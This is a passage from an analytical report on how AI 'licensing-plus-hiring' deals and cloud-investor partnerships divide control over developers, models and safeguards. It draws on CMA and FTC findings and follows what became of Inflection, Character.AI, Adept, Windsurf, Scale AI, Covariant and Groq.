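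The companies also had a director in common. The CMA identifies Reid Hoffman as a co-founder and board member of Inflection, and Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* lists him as an independent Microsoft director in 2024. The CMA's published decision does not discuss this overlap. The overlap is weak evidence of control, since the CMA's guidance says that the right to appoint a single board member is unlikely to confer material influence without other factors. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft appointed Hoffman to Inflection's board.

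Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, went further than the CMA by treating the deal as a de facto takeover of Inflection itself. It examined Microsoft's contracts with both Inflection and its shareholders, and valued the deal at more than €400 million, according to its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). Until this case, the authority had not considered itself able to address mass hiring under merger law, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025).

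The Bundeskartellamt saw more of the contracts than the public can, so its description deserves some weight. But it based its conclusion on the hiring and the terms for using Inflection's intellectual property, and it named no term that would let Microsoft direct the remaining company.

### Why Microsoft did not buy Inflection, and why the CMA cleared the deal

The main reason Microsoft gave for not buying Inflection was that it already had Copilot and did not need a second chatbot. The deal let Microsoft avoid taking on Inflection's chatbot, Pi, and the daily decisions about running it.

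The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth by UK web visits among the 14 chatbots the CMA assessed, with far fewer visits than the ninth. Its share barely changed between January and April 2024, while many rivals grew. Microsoft regularly tracked other competitors in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection.

Inflection had hoped to stand out through Pi's emotional intelligence, meaning its ability to converse in a supportive and natural way. Most competitors could not tell the CMA how good Pi was at this, partly because nobody had an objective way to measure it. Several thought other chatbots had similar abilities. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and the potential customers the CMA consulted saw nothing distinctive in what Inflection planned to offer.

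None of this is evidence that Inflection stayed independent. A platform can take complete control of a minor competitor without doing much harm to competition, so we can infer little from the clearance about how much control Microsoft gained.

It also gives only limited support to the argument that Inflection had little independence left to lose. The CMA doubted that Inflection would become a strong rival, but did not assume that the company would have failed without Microsoft. The CMA compared the deal with prior competitive conditions because nobody had asked for a different comparison.

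### Who decided before and after

The table below applies the published terms to the decisions an AI developer makes. Its source is the CMA's decision, except for the right to sell access through Azure, which Fast Company reported. No published clause allocates these decisions directly. The entries on new models are inferences from who employs the staff and which technology the licence covers.

| Decision | Before | After | Published evidence | Redacted or unknown |
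|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting research direction | Inflection | Microsoft for the hired team; Inflection for its remaining business | Job offers; Inflection's appointment of new managers | Microsoft's detailed plans for the team |
| Buying and allocating computing power | Inflection, with limits on how it could spend Microsoft's loan | Microsoft for the hired team and the clusters it obtained; Inflection for its own needs | Changes to the credit line; the CMA's remarks on the clusters | Which clusters Microsoft obtained, on what terms, and the remaining conditions of the loan |
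| Training new models | Inflection | Each company for its own models | Job offers; licence to existing technology | Whether Microsoft may retrain Inflection 2.5, and who would own the result |
| Releasing existing models | Inflection | Inflection; Microsoft may also sell access through Azure | Inflection's ownership; the non-exclusive licence | Whether either company can restrict the other's customers or uses |
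| Releasing new models | Inflection | Each company for its own models | Licence limited to technology that existed at signing | Whether Microsoft has any claim on Inflection's later models |
| Setting safeguards | Inflection | Inflection for Pi; Microsoft for its own products; unclear for Inflection 2.5 on Azure | No specific clause | Any tests or limits on use that the licence requires |
| Monitoring use and handling incidents | Inflection | Inflection for Pi, with some technical help from former staff; Microsoft for its own products | Transition services agreement | How long the help lasted, whether it covered incidents, and any duty to share warnings |
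| Withdrawing a model | Inflection | Inflection for Pi and its own copies of its models; unclear for any copy Microsoft holds | Inflection's ownership | When Inflection may end the licence or require Microsoft to stop using a model |

Microsoft gained the most influence over future work, because it could direct the people who would otherwise have built Inflection's next model and had obtained access to computing clusters. Inflection kept more rights over what already existed, and it used some of them when it limited Pi's free users.

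The evidence is thinnest on safety. In its published decision, the CMA mentions safety mainly as one of the qualities on which AI models compete. It was investigating competition, so it had little reason to record who tested a model or responded to an incident. The contracts may cover both.

Suppose Inflection found a way to make Inflection 2.5 give dangerous instructions, then corrected the model. Because the licence covers only the technology that existed at signing, Microsoft might have no right to the corrected version. Inflection might have no right to make Microsoft stop selling access to the old one. The two companies could still cooperate, and Microsoft could apply its own safeguards, but the published terms do not require either.

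### What the missing terms would settle

The full text of the licence would resolve most of the uncertainty about Inflection's existing models by showing whether Microsoft holds the weights, whether it can retrain the models or pass them to others, and when its rights end. If Microsoft had a permanent right to modify the models, with no restrictions on use, it could decide what to do with its copies almost entirely independently of Inflection. If Inflection could end the licence over unsafe use, it would still have some say over those copies.

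The licence might also restrict Inflection, although Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection's freedom to license its technology to others was "unfettered". If Inflection had promised to offer Microsoft new models first, or to get Microsoft's consent before licensing to certain rivals, the promise would contradict that statement and give Microsoft some control over the remaining company.

The credit agreement would show whether Microsoft, as a lender, has influence over Inflection. Under the CMA's guidance, a loan may confer material influence if the lender could threaten to withdraw it unless the borrower follows a particular commercial policy. An option to take control of the borrower, or a veto over its strategic decisions, may have the same effect if it goes beyond what the lender needs to protect its money.

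Financial dependence gives a lender control only if the lender can use it to affect strategic commercial decisions. A repayment schedule or a right to see the company's accounts would therefore be weak evidence of control. A veto over new licensing deals would be much stronger evidence, because Microsoft could use it to stop Inflection from supplying a competitor even though the licence was non-exclusive.

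## How an investing cloud company's rights compare

A large technology company can also get access to a developer's models by investing in the developer without hiring its staff. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All three investors are cloud companies that also supply computing power to the developers they fund and sell the developers' models to their own customers.

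A cloud company that invests in an AI developer may hold rights over a working developer for many years, whereas Microsoft has few published rights over what remains of Inflection and may not need them.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered the five companies to hand over their agreements and strategy papers, and to explain how the partnerships affected product releases and oversight. The order relied on section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study business practices without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the agency's technology staff reported the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

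The staff had to protect trade secrets, so they often attribute a term to "at least one partnership" without saying which one. Readers can see which rights exist but usually can't tell who holds them.

By the time of the study, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to public reports. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes. The cloud companies also had rights to some of the revenue from the developers' models.

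Much of the investment returns to the investor as spending on its cloud. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, while OpenAI committed billions to Microsoft's. One cloud company reasoned in an internal paper that it risked little, because it could resell or use any computing capacity that its partner failed to pay for.

At least one agreement lets the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one requires advance notice of important decisions. The FTC staff found that investors used such rights to varying degrees. Shared directors can also connect the companies. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years.

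In one partnership, the developer must keep the models on the investor's cloud on par with those it sells through its own application programming interface (API), the service that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. So it can't release a new model itself before the investor's cloud has it, or keep a much better version for its own customers. This term governs where and when a model comes out, but it doesn't let the investor order or forbid a release.

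The investing cloud companies also gain technical knowledge. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to models, training methods or source code, sometimes with a right to test or sell them. Some companies placed engineers in each other's teams, which one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one saw the partnership as a stopgap until its own models could compete. A partnership can therefore give the investor some of the know-how it would get by hiring the developer's team, but the team stays with the developer and continues to produce more.

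Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted to publish the study but objected to its section on possible future effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He told readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him.

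The objection is a fair criticism of the staff's speculation about whether other developers might struggle to get chips or engineers, but it doesn't undermine the description of the contracts, which Ferguson said added valuable insights. He also wanted the agency to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt competition.

### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

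The FTC staff did not decide whether any investor controlled a developer, but Britain's CMA considered the question in separate decisions on the same three partnerships. British law recognises material influence and, above it, de facto control, which is the ability to determine a company's policy without holding a majority of its votes. The CMA may review a deal that moves an investor from material influence to de facto control.

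Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA was too late to review that influence, so it examined whether the influence had grown into control. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but could not determine OpenAI's policy.

The inquiry began after a crisis at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow, and Microsoft promised a job to any who did. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that new directors would replace most of the board.

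The CMA found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. But OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition for his return, and Microsoft did not have the decisive say over the new board. The CMA called Microsoft an influential actor rather than the driver of events.

Microsoft had little formal power over OpenAI. It could not appoint a director, and its vetoes were mostly the usual investor protections. Earlier contracts had let it appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did. It briefly had the right to send a non-voting observer, which it gave up in July 2024.

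Microsoft's position as a supplier gave it more leverage. For years OpenAI could get computing power only from Microsoft, which limited OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA's published decision removes most of the details. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence over it, then in September 2024 described several ways Microsoft could put pressure on it. The two companies changed their computing terms soon afterwards, so by then OpenAI may have had a bargaining reason to stress its dependence.

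Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology was another source of influence. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The plan did not go ahead, but the public text does not show that Microsoft stopped it. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, add features for Google's file storage service and launch a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers. It also chose which models to develop.

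Those independent decisions counted against a finding of control. In *Open and shut?*, the law firm Macfarlanes expects such examples to be important evidence in later cases. It also says the companies may have changed some of their terms in response to the investigation. If so, the regulator may have reduced Microsoft's influence without having the power to order a change.

In the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*, the CMA's head of mergers pointed out that the decision does not clear the partnership of competition concerns, and critics linked the outcome to political pressure on the regulator.

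### Anthropic's two cloud investors

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and had no board seat. It could advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's.

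Anthropic had also avoided relying on one supplier. It bought computing power from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through both clouds and directly, and raised money from a range of investors. The CMA read the companies' internal documents and found that they were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters. None of the computing, distribution or funding agreements gave Google the power to materially influence Anthropic's policy, for example by requiring Google's consent to a decision.

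Amazon's influence over Anthropic is less clear. Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider and had similar rights to advise Anthropic's managers. But the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) reached no conclusion on material influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold and the two companies did not meet the share-of-supply test.

Amazon's role helped show that Anthropic did not depend on Google, but nobody has decided how much influence Amazon itself had. Both decisions describe the terms as they stood in 2024.

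### Why supply mattered more than shares

None of the three investors held enough votes to direct its developer, so any influence had to come mainly from elsewhere. A developer needs chips to train its models, and it may lose many customers if a large cloud company stops selling those models. The CMA therefore asks whether the developer depends so heavily on a supplier that the supplier can affect its commercial policy.

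This explains much of the difference between the OpenAI and Google decisions. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA focused on the non-exclusive supply and distribution terms when it cleared Google of material influence. In the OpenAI case, the CMA did not formally rank investment, computing and licensing, but it said OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing power had particularly affected its conclusion.

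A right to change suppliers can still be hard to use. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way 17 months later. A developer that has adapted its software to Amazon's own AI chips would also lose access to them if it left Amazon's cloud, because Amazon doesn't offer them anywhere else.

Shares can also give an investor influence if they come with a veto. When OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights to gain more influence. The CMA considered the right a normal investor protection, but thought Microsoft's possible use of it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

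### How the OpenAI terms changed

Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their contract at least three times since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The contracts are secret, so the table is based on the companies' summaries (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025; OpenAI, 2026), with details of the early terms from the CMA. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

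| Subject | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, through 2030, with an exception for AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products through 2032, including models after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through its API | Only on Microsoft's cloud | Still only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, except for US national security customers | On any cloud, with new products normally on Microsoft's first |
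| New computing power | Microsoft has the first chance to supply it | Microsoft loses that right; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services | No change announced |
| Revenue sharing | Payments in both directions | Continues until experts verify AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| Microsoft's stake | A share of profits, up to a limit | About 27% | Still a major shareholder |

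The October 2025 agreement accompanied OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft supported the restructuring and obtained a longer licence and a very large order for its cloud services. It also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, so its bargaining power was limited.

The same agreement shows that such an alliance can restrict research and release. OpenAI gained permission to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria, which implies that the contract had previously prevented it. Microsoft gained permission to pursue AGI alone or with others, but had to stay within limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI. The alliance thus restricted the investor as well as the developer, whereas no published term of a licensing-plus-hiring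 deal limits what the platform may build with its new staff.

Microsoft's rights under the October terms included model weights and the code for running and adapting models. Until 2030 or the verification of AGI, they also covered models that OpenAI meant to keep for internal use or research. This matters for safety because Microsoft might still have had some right to a model that OpenAI decided was too dangerous to release. The summary of the October terms does not explain what Microsoft could have done with such a model, and the April 2026 summary does not mention this part of the licence.

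Microsoft did not join OpenAI's funding round of up to $110 billion in February 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI’s 110B raise and says 'we’re still good'*. Two months later, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In return, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

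The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the April agreement also removed the clause that tied Microsoft's rights to AGI. The companies do not state this outright, but Microsoft says OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technological progress, which is consistent with the report.

Microsoft has also reduced its dependence on OpenAI. At its 2026 Build conference, it presented seven of its own models, including a reasoning model it trained without using OpenAI's models, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. An investor that can build its own leading models has less to lose if the developer refuses a request.

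### The two forms, right by right

The next table compares these alliances with the published terms of deals that combine licensing and hiring, mainly Microsoft's with Inflection. Investors' rights differ between partnerships, so an entry may apply to only one of them.

| Right or decision | Investing cloud company | Platform in a licensing-plus-hiring deal |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | No votes for Amazon or Google; about 27% of OpenAI for Microsoft, which could not appoint a director when the CMA decided the case | Usually none in the remaining company; sometimes a minority stake |
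| Research direction | The developer decides; the investor may have a right to give advice | The platform decides for the hired team |
| Computing power | The investor supplies it and may gain influence if the developer has few alternatives | The platform allocates its own chips to the team |
| Existing models | A licence or a right to sell access, often for years | A licence, which in Inflection's case covers technology that existed at signing |
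| Future models | Microsoft's OpenAI licence runs through 2032; Anthropic promised Amazon's customers access to future models | No published right to Inflection's later models; the platform normally owns what the hired team builds |
| Release | The developer decides, but the contract may restrict where, when or in what form | The platform decides for its new models; the remaining company decides for its own |
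| Inside information | May include training methods, finances and customer use | The team brings its knowledge; no published right to later information from Inflection |
| Safeguards | OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decides how much to spend on safety work; most detailed terms are secret | No published term divides responsibility |

An investor can therefore have more formal power over the developer as a company than a platform that licenses the models and hires the staff has over what remains of the developer. Microsoft's high degree of influence over OpenAI is better documented than any influence it has over Inflection today. But the platform that licenses and hires has more power over the work itself, because Microsoft had to negotiate with OpenAI over future models and does not have to negotiate with Inflection.

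The forms can overlap. Nvidia also supplies Groq with systems, so the CMA's question about dependence would apply there too.

### Which form leaves someone able to refuse

In an alliance, the developer remains a separate company that can refuse the cloud company something it needs. Suppose the cloud company wants a model with weaker safeguards, and the developer thinks it unsafe. The developer can decline to train it, and the cloud company then has to persuade the developer, find another one or do the work itself. After a licensing-plus-hiring deal, the platform can give the task to its own employees without asking the remaining company.

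Even in an alliance, the developer's ability to refuse is limited, because a supplier of scarce chips can make refusing difficult. A separate developer also isn't necessarily more cautious. It may want to release a model that its investor considers unsafe, and the investor may have no right to stop it.

The developer also needs its employees. In November 2023 OpenAI's board could lawfully dismiss Altman without Microsoft's consent, but it could not make the employees stay. Microsoft already had a licence and was offering the employees jobs. In an interview that week, which the FTC staff quote, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work. If the employees had accepted the jobs, Microsoft would have had the main parts of a licensing-plus-hiring deal without the board's agreement.

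## What the remaining company can still decide

After a licensing-plus-hiring deal, the remaining company's board can still appoint a chief executive, change the business, raise money, license the technology again or sell the company. Since their deals, Inflection has rebuilt a small business, Character.AI has gone bankrupt, and Groq has raised $1 billion.

### Inflection's return to consumers

Reid Hoffman was the only Inflection co-founder who did not leave for Microsoft. He stayed on the board and recruited Sean White, who had led research and development at Mozilla, as chief executive, according to Observer's *Inflection AI's Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026). Inflection has not raised new funding, but it has grown to about 60 employees, from the two Haekens counted after the deal.

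Under White, Inflection turned first to business customers. Fridman sees the shift as a sign that Microsoft had taken over Inflection's old mission. But in July 2026 Inflection tried again to win over consumers, announcing Pi Journeys, a version of its chatbot for people going through changes such as becoming a parent or starting a new career (Inflection AI, 2026). It also improved the original Pi's voice and memory and added tools for reminders and shopping.

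Inflection's new products complicate the European Commission's reasoning, which relied partly on Inflection's move to a different activity, because that move was not permanent. They also suggest that Inflection never promised Microsoft to stay out of consumer chatbots for good, though such a promise could have expired or Microsoft could have waived it.

Microsoft may no longer own any of Inflection. In a 2024 statement that Hutchinson quotes, Inflection's chief operating officer called it "a wholly independent company" and said Microsoft had no investment in it. Microsoft held shares before the deal, so Inflection had presumably bought them back. The statement doesn't mention Microsoft's loan.

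It is less clear whether Inflection can train a large model. The company attributes Pi Journeys partly to new approaches to fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a small amount of extra training. It says its products run on its own "stack", but that could include models built by others. A company of 60 people with no new funding probably could not afford to train a leading model from scratch. Inflection can therefore decide what Pi is for and how it talks to people, but it has less control over what the underlying model can do.

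### Character.AI from the Google deal to bankruptcy

When Character.AI's founders left for Google in August 2024, its general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO* reports that Google's licence is non-exclusive and covers the company's current language models. As with Inflection, nothing announced gave the platform a right to later models. Days after the founders left, about 100 employees questioned Perella about the company's future at a staff retreat in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025).

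Character.AI soon stopped building its own large models. It first explained that many more ready-made models were available than when it started, so it could use them alongside its own and concentrate on the later training that shapes a chatbot's behaviour (MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing Deal*). According to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*, Perella later told the Financial Times that the company had largely stopped competing with better-funded companies to build models.

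Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, told Wired that the company "gave up" on the founders' aim of building artificial general intelligence, according to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. By then the company relied mainly on open models from companies such as DeepSeek and Meta.

This change also reduced the company's control over safety, because other companies had already chosen the data its models learned from.

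Character.AI still made important decisions about safeguards. When Anand became CEO, he promised users a "less overbearing" filter in a letter reproduced in People Matters' *Character.AI names Karandeep Anand as CEO*. Later that year, while facing lawsuits over harm to young users, the company banned teenagers from talking to its chatbots (Engadget, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). Neither article describes any role for Google in these decisions.

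The deal had also made the employees the company's owners. By August 2025, the company had about 70 employees, and executives were discussing either selling it or raising a few hundred million dollars. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* puts its annual revenue then at about $30 million, mostly from subscriptions. Using other companies' models had cut development costs, but running them for 20 million monthly users still cost millions of dollars a month.

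No such investment appears to have followed. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an American procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. According to court papers cited in Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of the cost of computing power and skilled staff. Colin Adams, by then the chief executive, blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

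Anand had already left to become Disney's first chief technology officer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Disney also hired several of the company's technical staff and agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. According to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026), Disney would lend the hired staff back to help keep the platform running, much as Microsoft did for Inflection.

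Character.AI had in effect made a second licensing-plus-hiring deal. Disney's fee is less than 1% of the $2.7 billion that Google reportedly paid, and would cover less than three months of losses. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because Google's payment also bought out investors and Disney was dealing with a company about to enter bankruptcy. But the low price fits Hutchinson's view that the right to license technology to others loses much of its value once the founding engineers leave.

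In December Character.AI agreed to sell the rest of its business for just over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The board could choose to seek a sale, but the court must approve it. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, plans to keep the platform open. The attorneys general of 42 states had tried to block the auction because they feared that a buyer could obtain sensitive user data. Character.AI said that the accounts of users under 18 would not transfer.

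Staff ownership may end up worth nothing. Shareholders in a bankrupt company are normally paid only after its creditors, and Character.AI listed debts of $50 million to $100 million. The two sales together bring in about $52 million.

### Adept and Windsurf

Adept remained legally independent but had little money left to act on its own. Amazon reportedly paid $330 million, which together with Adept's remaining cash was enough to pay back Adept's investors, according to OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024), a summary of a press report. A company that gives its investors both its licence fee and its savings can't train another large model unless someone else pays for it.

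Accounts differ on what happened next. Hutchinson writes that Adept reorganised under new management and still operates independently. Haekens cites a Bloomberg report that Adept had four employees in August 2025. He seems to have concluded from the chief executive's departure that nobody was leading the company. The two accounts may describe different times. Neither mentions a new model or new investment.

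After Google hired Windsurf's leaders, the company's remaining owners sold it to Cognition within days. Until then, the roughly 250 employees left behind did not know whether they would get anything from the Google deal. *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, a post by the venture capital firm Founder Collective, describes most of them as "stranded" and argues that recent recruits would have received nothing without the sale to Cognition.

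Google's licence did not stop Cognition, another AI company, from buying Windsurf, along with its product and customers. That ordinary acquisition ended Windsurf's independence. Adept's board presumably had the same right to sell, but Adept had much less to offer a buyer.

### Scale AI's lost customers

Scale AI prepares training data for other companies, so it often learns what its customers want their next models to do. After Meta bought 49% of the company, Google, then Scale's largest customer, and OpenAI ended their contracts because they feared that confidential information would reach Meta, according to *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026), an essay published by the Federation of American Scientists.

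Scale still had the right to work for Meta's competitors, but it could not make them trust it. In July 2025, a month after the deal, Scale cut 200 jobs. Unlike Adept, it kept customers and a large workforce, so it still had a business to run. But Meta was now a minority shareholder, and Scale's other customers could not ignore Meta's interests.

### Groq's new money

Groq is the clearest evidence that a remaining company can recover. Its founder, its president and reportedly about 80% of its engineers moved to Nvidia, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank. Six months later, Groq raised $650 million (Jungco, 2026, *Groq Raises $650M to Expand AI Inference Cloud After Nvidia Deal*). It raised another $350 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised Groq.

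The investment firm Disruptive led the August round. It had also led the last round before the Nvidia deal (Groq, 2025), so an investor that knew the company from before was willing to fund it afterward.

Groq is using the money to build data centres. Pulse 2.0's *Groq Raises $350 Million Series A At $3.5 Billion Valuation* reports that the company plans to expand its computing capacity from 54 megawatts to more than 200 during 2027, and that more than six million developers use its service. Groq had claimed just over two million in September 2025. If both counts use the same definition, its user base has multiplied since most of its engineers left.

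After the deal, Groq seems to have expanded the part of its business that depended least on the chip designers, its cloud service. SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026) describes this as a change of direction, but Groq already supplied computing power to developers before the deal.

That option exists because Groq makes chips. Unlike an AI model, a chip in a data centre can keep earning money for years, because customers can run newer models on it. Groq and Character.AI both came to rely on models built by other companies, but Character.AI had to pay for the computing power to run them, while Groq sells it.

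Groq's recovery is therefore weak evidence about whether a company that makes models could recover the same way. None of the remaining companies described here is known to have trained a leading model since its deal. Groq has also become less distinctive. *Groq Raises $350M to Expand AI Cloud With NVIDIA Infrastructure* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the company spent years selling an alternative to the kind of chip Nvidia makes before turning to Nvidia's systems.

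### The Covariant complaint

A nominally non-exclusive licence can still limit the remaining company. The contract might cap what the company earns from other customers, exclude certain industries, or require the platform's consent to each new licence. A complaint about Covariant, which builds AI for warehouse robots, alleges that Amazon's contract contained such restrictions.

In an August 2024 deal, Amazon hired three of Covariant's founders and about a quarter of its staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its robotics models (The Decoder's *Amazon acqui-hires Covariant for foundational robotics models and key AI talent*). Covariant had more than 160 employees and had reportedly been valued at $625 million, according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires Covariant founders, inks licensing deal with robotics AI startup*. Covariant kept its customers and one co-founder, and Ted Stinson became chief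 executive (*Amazon Boosted by Covariant*).

A whistleblower later complained to regulators that Amazon's deal with Covariant was a disguised acquisition. Amazon's position was that it had bought a non-exclusive licence and left Covariant free to make other deals, according to Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2025), which summarises a Washington Post report.

Another summary of the Post's report, *Whistleblower alleges Amazon's AI licensing deal violated antitrust laws*, puts the payment at $380 million. It reports an allegation that the contract restricted Covariant's sales of its technology to other companies and left it a "zombie" with limited prospects. It also includes a denial that the deal limited Covariant's ability to compete. The FTC confirmed that it was reviewing the complaint, and no outcome is public.

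This evidence is weak because it is a second-hand account of an allegation about a secret contract. But if the allegation is true, Amazon's licence might count as "exclusive in fact" under the agencies' 2017 guidance, which would undermine the usual reason for not reporting such a deal.

A limit on sales would also give Amazon power over one of Covariant's most important decisions, whom to supply. Amazon would not control the whole company, because Covariant could still choose its own managers and research projects. But if sales to other customers were Covariant's main source of money, the limit could affect nearly everything else it did.

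Some other deals appear to lack such restrictions. Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection could license its technology freely, and Character.AI was able to offer Disney a permanent licence after its deal with Google. Either contract could still contain narrower limits, such as a ban on supplying particular rivals.

### Whether the deals caused the decline

Developers in trouble are more likely to sign these deals, so some of the remaining companies that declined would probably have done so anyway. Their decline is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the deals leave little behind. OODA Loop's summary describes struggling start-ups asking large technology companies for bailouts in 2024, and counts at least three that such deals had rescued. Haekens, who generally considers the deals harmful, accepts that an ordinary acquihire does not harm competition if the start-up would otherwise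 have closed.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the record could be. Suppose 80% of struggling developers and 20% of healthy ones fail within two years, whether or not they sign a deal. If 90% of the developers that sign are struggling, 74% of them will fail. If only 20% of those that do not sign are struggling, 32% of them will fail. The deal would appear to raise the failure rate by 42 percentage points even though it had no effect.

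The table below compares the seven companies. A dash means that the accounts cited in this section and earlier ones give no clear answer.

| Company | Condition before the deal | Staff hired away | New outside money since | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Chatbot no longer gaining users; limited ability to raise capital | Almost all | None | About 60 staff, August 2026 |
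| Adept | Among the start-ups described as rescued | Two-thirds | — | Four staff, August 2025 |
| Character.AI | Among the start-ups described as rescued | About 23% | None apart from the Google deal | Bankrupt, with a sale awaiting approval, December 2026 |
| Covariant | — | About 25% | — | Operating with its customers after the deal, 2024 |
| Scale AI | Google was its largest customer | Chief executive and a few researchers | Meta's investment, as part of the deal | Operating after job cuts, 2025 |
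| Windsurf | OpenAI's planned purchase had fallen through | Leaders and core researchers | Bought by Cognition | Part of Cognition |
| Groq | Had raised $750 million three months earlier | Reportedly 80% of engineers | $1 billion | Operating and expanding, August 2026 |

Among the seven companies, the share of staff who left did not predict what happened next. Character.AI kept more than three-quarters of its employees and went bankrupt, while Inflection lost nearly everyone and survived. Seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, but what a company had left to sell seems to have mattered at least as much as how many people it lost.

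Selection is least convincing as an explanation for Groq. Investors had valued the company at $6.9 billion in September 2025, and Crowdfund Insider's *Groq Valuation Halves to $3.5bn in $350m Funding Round* compares that with its August 2026 valuation of $3.5 billion. Groq had just raised $750 million before the deal and was not obviously in trouble, so it probably lost its chip business because of the deal. Its shareholders did not necessarily lose money, however. Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion, almost three times the September 2025 valuation, although former engineers dispute how Groq's leaders divided the money.

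There is also good evidence that Meta's stake caused Scale to lose customers. Google and OpenAI reportedly left because of it, and Scale's earlier finances cannot explain their departure.

Character.AI is much harder to judge. Losing its founders may have made it less able to develop its product or raise money, but it also faced lawsuits, state investigations and high computing costs. It might have stopped training large models even without the deal. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, a 2024 article, observes that few companies could afford to keep building such models, and that freely available ones had begun to match the best. The Google deal also brought Character.AI additional funding, without which the company might have failed sooner.

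### What comparison would show a cause

To measure the effect of these deals, a researcher would need developers that were similar beforehand. They should have had about the same amount of cash relative to their spending, equally good models and similar access to chips. Some would then sign a deal and others would not. After two years, the researcher could compare how many in each group still existed, had raised money or had trained a new model. The estimated effect on survival, for example, would be:

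*share of signers still operating − share of similar non-signers still operating*

In the invented example above, this comparison would correctly give zero, because struggling signers fail as often as struggling non-signers. But start-ups rarely publish their cash reserves, and those that look alike from outside may differ in ways only their managers and the platform know.

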